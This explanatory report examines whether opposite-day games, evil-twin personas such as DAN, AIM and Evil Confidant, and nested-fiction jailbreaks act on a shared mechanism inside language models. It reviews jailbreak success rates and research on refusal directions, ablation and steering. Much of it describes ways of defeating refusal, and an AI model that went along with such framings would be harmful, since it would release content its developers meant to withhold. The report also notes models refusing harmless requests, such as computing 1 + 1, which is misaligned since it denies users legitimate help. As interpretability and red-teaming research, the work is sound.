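# Inverted-norm framings, from opposite-day games to evil-twin personas: do they share a mechanism inside language models?

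## What an inverted-norm framing is and how its effects are measured

Opposite day is a children's game in which players say the reverse of what they mean. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play it too. If a user announces that today is opposite day, the model starts to give wrong answers on purpose. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used a short script in which the user declares opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. In the scripted reply, the model agrees by denying that it is opposite day. Two practice questions follow with false answers, one of them that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this script, Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B answered 11.8% of a set of basic yes/no questions correctly, compared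 with 99.0% without it. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must still be drawing on the right answers to get so many questions wrong.

An inverted-norm framing is a prompt that sets up a situation in which the usual standard of what is right, true or allowed is reversed. Opposite day, for example, reverses what counts as true. Other framings reverse what is allowed, such as by introducing a second persona that wants whatever the assistant refuses, or an invented universe whose laws make a harmful act count as good. People use these permission-reversing framings as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Although all these framings look similar as text, they may not act on the same mechanism inside a model.

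The definition leaves a good deal out. A request to write as a nineteenth-century sailor sets up a local world, but right and wrong stay where they were. A user who claims to be an administrator is asking for an exemption from the rules, which is different from turning them around. Prompts that hide a request in code, translation or euphemism are further off still. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted jailbreaks into seven families, drawing on earlier taxonomies and on 1,364 attack conversations that they collected from students. Role play, games and fiction share one family, while encoding and obfuscation have their own. The separation matters for what follows. When someone disguises a request, the model may fail to refuse simply because it never registers what the request is about. An inverted-norm framing can leave the request in plain words,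 and then the explanation has to lie elsewhere. (Real attacks often combine techniques, so a clean example of either is rarer than the taxonomy suggests.)

Developers want models to go along with some inverted-norm framings. Under the norms Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a false statement is not a lie if both sides know it doesn't express the speaker's own view, so wrong answers on opposite day are not lies. Users may also set up a game early in a conversation that governs how Claude treats later instructions. But Anthropic wants Claude to break character when someone uses role-play as a jailbreak. A model that met these norms would follow a reversed rule about truth but not one about harm, so being unable to play along at all would also be a defect.

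A model's willingness to play and its refusals both come from training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict how a document continues. Documents contain liars, villains and games with odd rules, so the model learns to continue those too. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The resulting chat model answers as the Assistant by default and declines some requests. Marks and colleagues favour the view that it still predicts text and that the Assistant is one of many characters it can produce, but they are unsure how complete this view is.

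### Activations and directions

A model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each layer, it holds a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen 3.5-9B, one of the models that Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, examined, the list has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as two additions, here slightly simplified:

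x̃ = x + Attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token's activation separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, where it stays until a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can therefore add a vector partway through the model and expect later layers to use it.

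A direction is a vector in this space along which some property appears to vary. The simplest way to find one is to take a difference of means, for example by running the model on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, averaging the activations of each group, and subtracting one average from the other.

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 training requests of each type. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and every template token after the user's request, then kept the one that worked best on held-out requests. This vector is the refusal direction, and adding or removing it controls whether the model refuses. The last of the template tokens, called the assistant-start tokens, open the model's reply. Researchers often measure there because the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer.

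Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference of means is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives the unit direction r̂ = (1, 0). Now a new request comes in with the activation (3.5, 2). Its projection on the direction is the dot product

(3.5, 2) · (1, 0) = 3.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3.5

which lies much closer to the harmful average of 4 than to the harmless average of 1. The second number has no effect on this score. It might carry the topic of the request, or its language.

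Ablation removes the component along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ = (3.5, 2) − 3.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 2)

The projection is now 0 and the second number is unchanged. Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction. Adding the full difference (3, 0) to the harmless average (1, 1) gives the harmful average (4, 1).

Ablation sets the request's value along the direction to zero, but harmless requests sit at 1, so the ablated request has moved past them. Srivastav uses a version of ablation that subtracts only the deviation from the overall mean. If the two groups are the same size, that mean is (2.5, 1), and the request ends up at (2.5, 2), midway between the groups along the direction. Two experimenters who both report ablating a direction may therefore have changed the model in noticeably different ways.

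To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. If a framing moves the average harmful request from (4, 1) to (2, 3), the shift is (−2, 2), and its cosine with r̂ is −2 / 2.83, or about −0.71. The framing pushes the request against the harmful direction, but it also moves it just as far along the other axis, which a researcher who tracked only r̂ would miss. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 would be far larger than expected by chance.

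A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and uses the result as a score for, say, harmfulness. Researchers usually summarise how well the score works with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If a framing lowers the AUROC to 0.5, the probe can no longer tell the two groups apart, but at 0 it still separates them perfectly, with every harmless request scoring above every harmful one. A framing could also lower every score by the same amount without changing the AUROC, and that shift could stop an alarm with a fixed threshold from going off.

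### Correlation and cause

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but even information that is easy to read off may play no part in what the model writes next. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to change the activations and observe the model's behaviour.

Srivastav did this with a harmless property, the language of the reply. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding an English-to-Chinese direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in the output Chinese. A random direction of the same size gave 2.7%. This control is needed because any large enough change to a model's activations can disrupt its output. The effect of ablation depended on the layer. When the model was writing in Chinese, removing the language component in early and middle layers left the proportion of Chinese characters near its usual 89%, while removing it at the last layer cut the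 proportion to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets this as the model falling back on English, but does not conclude that the direction is strictly necessary.

Steering can also produce the target behaviour while leaving the model unable to do its task. On 200 school science questions, strong steering produced Chinese in every response but never a valid final answer. Measuring only the language would have made this look like a complete success. More generally, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) acknowledges, steering puts a model into states outside its normal range. It can show that a direction can drive a behaviour, but not whether ordinary prompts drive the behaviour through that direction. Ablation seems better suited to testing that.

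Ablating a single direction is a less decisive test than it looks. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated the direction that a probe had found, then trained a fresh probe on what was left. The fresh probe matched the original's accuracy almost exactly (0.988 against 0.987 in one case, and 1.000 both times in another). Suppose a model stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y), so the model still holds the fact, but performance collapses if the rest of the model also reads the first copy and is unchanged if it reads the second. When Jiang instead removed directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, against less than 0.03 for random subspaces of equal size. Some of those representations had looked inert under single-direction ablation. Jiang's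 models are tiny by the standards of chat assistants, with at most about 410 million parameters, but a model of any size could store a fact more than once. If removing one direction doesn't change what a framing does, the framing may still work through the property that the direction was supposed to capture.

### What would count as a shared mechanism?

Two framings have a shared outcome if they produce the same behaviour, for example if an opposite-day game and an evil-twin persona both get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They have a shared trace if they produce the same measured change, such as a similar drop in the activation's projection on the refusal direction. A shared cause is a stronger claim. It means that both framings produce their effect along the same internal path, so an intervention on that path that undoes one effect will also undo the other.

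The same behaviour under two framings is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of internal connections that carry out a task, in several variants of the same task. Circuits from one variant often failed on another, and for some pairs neither circuit explained the other variant. Arithmetic had no such pairs, so changing the surface form of a task does not always change the mechanism. A single model can also have several mechanisms for one behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) recovered three mechanisms for choosing pronouns, based on who the pronoun belongs to, on stereotype and on recency. Which one was easiest to recover depended on the model.

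A shared trace is better evidence, and much of the evidence on framings is of this kind. It can still mislead, because different components can write similar things into the residual stream. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, make this objection to studies of grammar that look only at the stream. They used activation patching, which copies one component's activation from one run of the model into another, to find which components were responsible. A linguist might well have expected a single mechanism for each of the two phenomena they tested. For sentences in which a word like "who" stands in for a missing object, the same few attention units mattered across seven constructions. For words like "any", which need something like a negation or a question to license them, the important components varied between constructions.

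The most direct test for a shared cause is transfer. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) trained a direction that switches a model from "is" to "are" in English, then intervened on the same direction while the model read other languages. Across fifteen languages and three grammatical phenomena, in models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, such transfers worked better than controls that used unrelated words or other constructions. They worked best between languages with similar syntax, so the degree of sharing varied. Kumon and Yanaka found that directions trained this way can overfit to a narrow vocabulary, but the results mostly held up in Boguraev and colleagues' extra tests with new words.

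To apply this test to framings, researchers would measure what the opposite-day game changes inside the model, reverse that change while the model is under the evil-twin persona, and see whether refusal returns. A random change of the same size should not restore refusal, and the model should still answer harmless requests. The last condition is especially important because Arditi and colleagues could make a model refuse to list the benefits of yoga by adding the refusal direction. A strong enough push on the final step towards refusal will therefore restore it under any framing, whatever the framing did earlier. Reversing the persona's change should also restore refusal under the game. If it doesn't, even though the game's reversal works on the persona, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may only overlap.

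*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether different computations pass through a common internal interface, adds a safeguard, which is to treat sharing as one hypothesis among several and report how often the procedure finds sharing where there is none. Encoded requests provide an easy check of this kind for framings. They can also get past refusal, but probably through a different mechanism, so a test that found they shared one with opposite-day games would need to be re-examined before anyone trusted its results on evil-twin personas.

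## Games, split personas and hypothetical worlds

An opposite-day game, an evil twin and an invented universe each reverse a different part of the exchange. The opposite-day game reverses the rule for a correct answer, so the model has to work out its usual reply and give the opposite. The assistant is still the speaker, and the facts don't change. The game is harmless when the usual reply is a true statement, as in the version that Lampinen and colleagues scripted, but when the usual reply is a refusal, the same rule makes refusing incorrect.

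A split-persona prompt introduces an alter ego whose values are the opposite of the assistant's and asks for that character's answer, either instead of the assistant's or alongside it. The prompt doesn't tell the assistant that harm is now good, and the assistant can still refuse if the prompt also asks for its own answer.

A hypothetical world reverses the norms of the setting. The prompt places the request inside a story, a story within a story, or a universe with other laws or ethics, where an act that is harmful in our world can count as good and the people who do it can be decent by local standards. Most fiction doesn't reverse right and wrong, but studies of fictional jailbreaks rarely separate out the stories that do.

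This report divides the family this way because a model might represent who is speaking, what the world is like and what a good answer looks like in separate places. Games, personas and worlds would then act on different parts of the model. Or the model might combine everything into one estimate of whether to comply, in which case the division describes only the prompts. Other taxonomies divide the prompts differently. *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts jailbreaks into pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. It puts character role play under pretending but DAN, the best-known jailbreak character, under privilege escalation. That makes sense for a catalogue of attackers' tactics, but it separates two prompts that both replace the speaker.

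Real prompts mix these types. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them by similarity of wording. One of the larger groups, which they call "Opposite", combines an opposite game with a split persona by setting up two roles, the second of which always contradicts the first. Prompts in the "Virtualization" group set up a fictional world and place the rest of the attack inside it, and another group has both "fictional" and "evil twin" among its ten most characteristic keywords. When a prompt like this succeeds, identifying which element made it work requires varying the persona, scenario and instructions separately.

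*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) studies prompts that pair a request with its semantic opposite. These prompts look like inverted-norm framings but don't belong with them, because they reverse the request and leave the norms unchanged.

### From DAN to nested fiction

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were soon trading jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord. The most famous was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character who supposedly doesn't have to follow the assistant's rules. The earliest DAN-type prompt that Shen and colleagues found dates from 8 January 2023. Their collection has fewer than ten jailbreaks of any kind from December 2022, so the character may well be older. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once.

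DAN is a borderline case of an inverted-norm framing, since the character has no rules rather than reversed ones. Later characters went further, including Evil Confidant, a villain by name, and AIM, which stands for "always intelligent and Machiavellian". Both were circulating by April 2023.

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) then automated the work by having one language model write prompts that steer another into a character likely to go along with a harmful request. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open-weight model Vicuna-33B. The automatic grader missed about a third of the harmful replies in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rates were probably higher.

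These rates are hard to interpret. Some of the test questions were innocuous on their face, such as one about the roles of men and women in society. A model without a persona can answer that harmlessly, so the low starting rate includes both refusals and ordinary good answers. The persona prompts were also especially effective at producing xenophobia (96.30% across the three models) and sexism (80.74%), where speaking in character is itself the harm. A persona can do that without overcoming any refusal, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when a model would otherwise have declined.

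Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DeepInception*, tested fiction nested inside fiction. They report "harmfulness" of 41.6% on GPT-4 and 71.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. These figures aren't directly comparable with Shah and colleagues'. Many of the weakest results in the paper are exactly 20%, which suggests a graded score with a floor of 20% rather than a count of successful attacks. Li and colleagues describe the model as hypnotised and liken the effect to the Milgram experiments, in which people gave what they thought were electric shocks on an authority's orders. They took no measurements inside a model, so they offer an analogy rather than a mechanism.

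### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the most influential explanation from this period, proposing two ways in which safety training can fail. *Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. A prompt can set these goals against each other, so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or writing very unlikely text. *Mismatched generalization* arises because pre-training covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so the model can handle some kinds of input on which it never learned to refuse.

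For competing objectives, Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Schematically, training maximises

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The reward reflects human preferences, including preferences about safety. It is never the only term, so a model can give up some reward in order to stay close to how it wrote before. If we drop the last term and treat complying and refusing as the only two replies, the best possible model satisfies

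odds of complying after training = odds before × exp(−(reward for refusing − reward for complying) / β)

If the earlier model was equally likely to comply with a plain harmful request or refuse it, and the exponential factor is 1/1,000, training lowers the odds of complying to 1 to 1,000. If the model is instead playing a villain, refusing might be so out of character that the earlier model's odds were 2,000 to 1 in favour of complying. The reward penalises compliance exactly as much as before, but the odds after training are still 2 to 1 in favour, which is a failure through competing objectives.

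Mismatched generalization affects the other factor. The earlier odds can stay at 1 to 1, but if safety training never covered this kind of prompt, the model might in effect have learned a factor of 1/2 instead of 1/1,000. It would then comply one time in three. The numbers are invented and real models only approximate this optimum, but a framing could act on either factor or both.

Wei and colleagues tested the ideas on 32 harmful requests drawn from safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. In one test of competing objectives, GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when told to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, and with 6% when told to begin with a plain "Hello!" It complied with 25% when given rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when those rules were reversed. These differences amount to five and eight requests, which is enough to notice an effect but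 too few to measure its size precisely.

Encoded requests served as the main example of mismatched generalization, and unlike role play, they worked better on the more capable model. The strongest version of an encoding attack succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't make sense of the input. The role-play prompt AIM succeeded on 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Even a weak model can play a villain, but a model has to be fairly capable before an encoding can get around its safety training.

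Wei and colleagues apply the idea of competing objectives to DAN, whose prompt contains many instructions about playing the part. They don't discuss opposite games or invented worlds, so we have to derive what the two ideas predict for those framings.

If competing objectives explain opposite games, the model follows the game's rule as it would any other instruction, and each practice round adds to a pattern that text prediction favours continuing. The effect should then grow with each round, and false answers should be easier to get than harmful ones, because safety training discourages harmful answers more strongly. If mismatched generalization is the cause, the games work because safety training contained many harmful requests but few under a rule of opposites. The number of rounds should then matter less than how unfamiliar the rule is, and a modest number of training examples with reversed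 rules should remove most of the effect.

If competing objectives explain split personas, compliance should depend on how out of character a refusal would be. Mismatched generalization would have to involve a change of speaker, since the request is often in plain words and safety training surely covered it. Developers train the Assistant's replies, and the habit of refusing may not carry over to words that the model attributes to someone else. Prompts that ask for both voices can test this. If the assistant refuses and the alter ego complies in the same reply, the model has evidently recognized the request as one to refuse, so any failure to generalize concerns who is speaking.

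If hypothetical worlds work because the model's objectives compete, a world should be more effective the more its story would break down if the narrator refused. If they work because safety training has a gap, their effectiveness should depend on how well that training covered each kind of fiction, regardless of how much the plot depends on the harmful act.

The ideas also imply different fixes. More safety data can fill a gap in coverage, but Wei and colleagues argue that it cannot remove a conflict built into the training objective. The evidence at first seems to favour a gap in coverage. Wei and colleagues cite signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Of the four popular role-play prompts they tried on it, three, including AIM, never succeeded, and the fourth succeeded 9% of the time. OpenAI seems to have done something similar later in 2023. When Shen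 and colleagues ran 55 jailbreaks from the larger groups against successive versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5% in March, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November.

But both models also refused harmless requests under the same prompts. The November version of GPT-3.5 refused even to work out 1 + 1. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves, and when they reworded the prompts, average success recovered to between 27% and 39%. The models seem to have been reacting more to the wording of the prompts than to harm in the requests. Blocking the prompts in this way doesn't explain why the framing worked in the first place.

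A result about Evil Confidant shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. The character never succeeded on GPT-4 as an ordinary user message, but it succeeded on 53% of requests when Wei and colleagues put it in the system prompt, where developers place standing instructions. The model may have given the instructions more weight because a system prompt carries more authority, or safety training may have included few villainous system prompts.

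Later work has the same problem. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests combinations of attacks that a model resists one at a time, and treats their success as support for mismatched generalization because the combination takes the model beyond what safety training covered. But a combination also gives the model more instructions that compete with refusing. Two years after Wei and colleagues published their account, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a "prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for the failures "insufficiently understood".

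The account concerns training, and the same training failure could produce several different internal mechanisms. A villain persona might weaken the model's signal to refuse, or leave the signal intact and override it later. It might also replace the model's current character, as in the Waluigi hypothesis, which holds that training a model to be one character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

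### How well the framings work in 2026

Old role-play prompts still work on some small open-weight models. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested 35 attack methods with 300 harmful requests on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. On two of the five models, the most successful method was a role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues had already tested. AIM succeeded over 90% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and a "developer mode" persona succeeded 40% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the interpretability evidence comes from models of about this size.

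Fixed jailbreak prompts have almost stopped working on frontier models. Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful. In the tree search attack, an attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's replies.

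| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates, including DAN-style role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion, including role play and hypotheticals | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The static row pools six techniques, most of them unrelated to personas, but it still sets an upper bound on DAN's success rate. Each technique accounts for 7,826 attempts, so even if DAN-style role play had produced all 80 successes against Opus 4.8, its success rate would be about 1%. The six techniques together succeeded 17 times against Fable 5, so the upper bound there is about 0.2%.

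The persuasion row is harder to interpret because it combines role play and hypotheticals with appeals to authority, which don't reverse any norm. The jump from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is large, but Franco also switched to a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size.

Fable 5's rates are also low partly because it returned an empty response to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1), but persuasion succeeded 3.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Empty responses therefore don't fully explain Fable 5's resistance to persuasion.

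OpenAI's *path to astra* reports a similar improvement against known attacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra the company's most robust frontier model to date. Half of the prompts in its static tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the results don't depend only on familiarity with attacks from training. In another test, attackers can adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. This standard is demanding because a model that withstood 99% of independent attempts would withstand a hundred in a row only 37% of the time.

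These tests leave out the separate classifiers that companies run alongside their models, and Franco's study doesn't account for them. Attacks on the finished products should therefore succeed less often. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but acknowledged that its cybersecurity classifiers also block some harmless uses. In June it had said that Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but that its tests showed a minor regression on harmful system prompts. The system prompt is also where Evil Confidant had succeeded on GPT-4.

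None of these sources gives separate rates for opposite games, split personas and hypothetical worlds, so they don't show which type has held up best. Franco read individual replies from a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that roughly a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. In these replies, the model typically declined the framing and then supplied what the request had asked for. A study that looked only at whether the model began by refusing would have counted them as safe.

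## First view: the framings suppress a refusal signal

The simplest proposed account of what a jailbreak does inside a model is that it weakens the signal that makes the model refuse. On this view, an opposite-day game, an evil twin and an invented universe use different text but all weaken the same signal. Once that signal is weak enough, the model answers.

For this view to be right, a model must have one signal that controls refusal, the framings must lower that signal, and the drop must cause the model to answer. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order.

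### A direction that turns refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues provided the main evidence for a single signal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. To choose among the candidate directions (160 for Llama 3 8B, one for each pairing of 32 layers and five assistant-start tokens), they scored each one by the log-odds of refusal:

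log(probability that the reply opens like a refusal / probability that it doesn't)

They chose the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on 32 held-out harmful requests. Adding it to harmless requests also had to make refusal more likely than not, and ablating it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only block the "I" that begins "I cannot".

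On Llama 3 8B, ablating the chosen direction lowered the average score on harmful requests to −9.7, or odds of about 1 to 16,500 of opening with a refusal. Adding the direction on harmless requests raised the score to 7.7, or odds of about 2,200 to 1 in favour of refusing. The effect of adding the direction varied a lot between models. On Llama 3 70B, the score reached only 0.1, or about even odds.

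Arditi and colleagues then tested the directions on new requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Ablating a model's direction at every layer and token lowered its refusal rate and led it to give unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

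They also built the ablation into the models' weights, so that no component could write along the direction, and tested the models on 159 harmful requests from a second benchmark, HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded. The persona templates are DAN-type prompts written by humans.

| Model | Plain request | Persona templates | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
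|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

On the Qwen models, removing the direction worked much better than the persona templates, so suppressing this one signal would be more than enough to explain the templates' success. With its default system prompt in place, however, Llama 2 70B rarely complied even after the direction was removed. The prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but its wording can't fully explain this, because the same prompt barely affected the edited Qwen models. Some of the failed attacks may have been poor answers rather than refusals. Still, Llama 2 seems to have had some way of not complying that didn't depend on this direction, so calling the direction "necessary" is too strong for at least one family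 of models.

### What jailbreaks do to the signal

Researchers have traced this suppression most fully with an adversarial suffix, which is not an inverted-norm framing but a string of apparent gibberish that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request. Arditi and colleagues took a suffix that worked on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and appended it to 128 requests that the model normally refuses. The activations at the last token had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction when the requests had no suffix, and a random suffix of the same length left the similarity high. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those on harmless requests.

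They also looked at the eight attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that usually contribute most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the request, but when the suffix was present they attended to it instead. This traces a fairly complete path from the text to a weaker signal, though only for one suffix in one small model.

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many types of jailbreak, including the personas AIM, Evil Confidant and a version of developer mode. For each type they computed a jailbreak vector:

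v = mean(requests inside the jailbreak) − mean(the same requests in plain form)

The cosines between vectors for different jailbreak types fell mainly between 0.4 and 0.6. That is far above chance, but some of the overlap could simply reflect that most jailbreaks make a prompt longer and add instructions, both of which a model presumably represents.

The transfer test is more informative. Ball and colleagues found that the vector from one type of jailbreak could be used to make other types less effective, including types with quite different content. They used random vectors as a control. The tests covered all three personas, so they are direct evidence that at least some inverted-norm framings share something with other jailbreaks, but they didn't cover opposite games.

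Ball and colleagues then asked whether the shared component was a drop in how harmful the request appears in the model's activations. They contrasted harmful and harmless requests to get a harmfulness direction, and measured how far each jailbreak moved the activations along it. Most of the effective types moved them toward the harmless end. In the version published in 2026, they say that effective jailbreaks "noticeably reduce" the model's perception of harmfulness.

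Arditi and colleagues used almost the same contrast and acknowledge that their refusal direction might represent harm or danger. The two studies may therefore have measured nearly the same signal under different names, though other researchers have found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

The size of the drop in the harmfulness reading is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak works. On a Qwen model, Evil Confidant lowered the reading only slightly but succeeded 96.88% of the time. A refusal threshold can't explain why a jailbreak type with a small drop would beat one with a larger drop, because both start from the same readings when applied to the same requests on the same model. A smaller drop could matter more only if the starting readings differed. For example, if the model refuses whenever the reading is above 3, a drop from 3.2 to 2.9 matters more than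 a drop from 6 to 4. Evil Confidant, as clear a reversed persona as any in the literature, seems to have an effect that this measurement misses.

A study of another persona suggests what the missing part might be. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) search for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse a particular jailbroken request. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Their method takes the value of one feature at one token in the plain request, which the model refused, and copies it into the jailbroken request. It repeats this until the first word of the reply matches the refusal.

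On Llama 3.1 8B this took about six to eight changes on average. For one "Developer Mode" prompt it took two, both at layer 11. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, as the suppression view would predict. The other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja interpret this to mean that the persona suppressed a signal of harm and also made the request look like routine programming. This is a single prompt, and they admit they probably misread one feature in a related analysis at an earlier layer. But a study that tracks only harmfulness or refusal could easily miss the second change.

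Ordinary characters can also affect how easily a jailbreak succeeds. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using descriptions of five personality traits. None of the characters made any of the seven models answer a plain harmful request. But a conscientious character raised the success rate of one existing attack on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. The same character had little or no effect on two other attacks against that model.

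On Llama 2 13B, Park and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell successful attacks from failed ones just before the reply began. The probe's average score under each system prompt correlated at 0.94 with the attack's success rate. This is weaker support for a common refusal signal than it looks, because the correlation rests on six system prompts and the probe was trained on outcomes under those same prompts. A probe that predicts individual successes well will almost inevitably give higher averages where successes are more common. On a new set of role prompts that users had shared online, the correlation was 0.61. Park and colleagues don't claim that their axis causes anything, and it isn't the direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

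### More than one refusal direction

If refusal depends on several signals, two framings could both suppress refusal by acting on different ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for additional signals by training directions instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to meet three goals. Ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

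They then extended the method to search for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone is the set of all directions

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are perpendicular to one another and every r in the set controls refusal. With two of them, the cone is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although ablation with some of the sampled directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported larger cones.

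A cone of refusal directions could still reflect a single mechanism, because perpendicular directions can feed into the same later computation. For example, when Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a trained direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, the difference-of-means direction also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which ablating either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-of-means direction.

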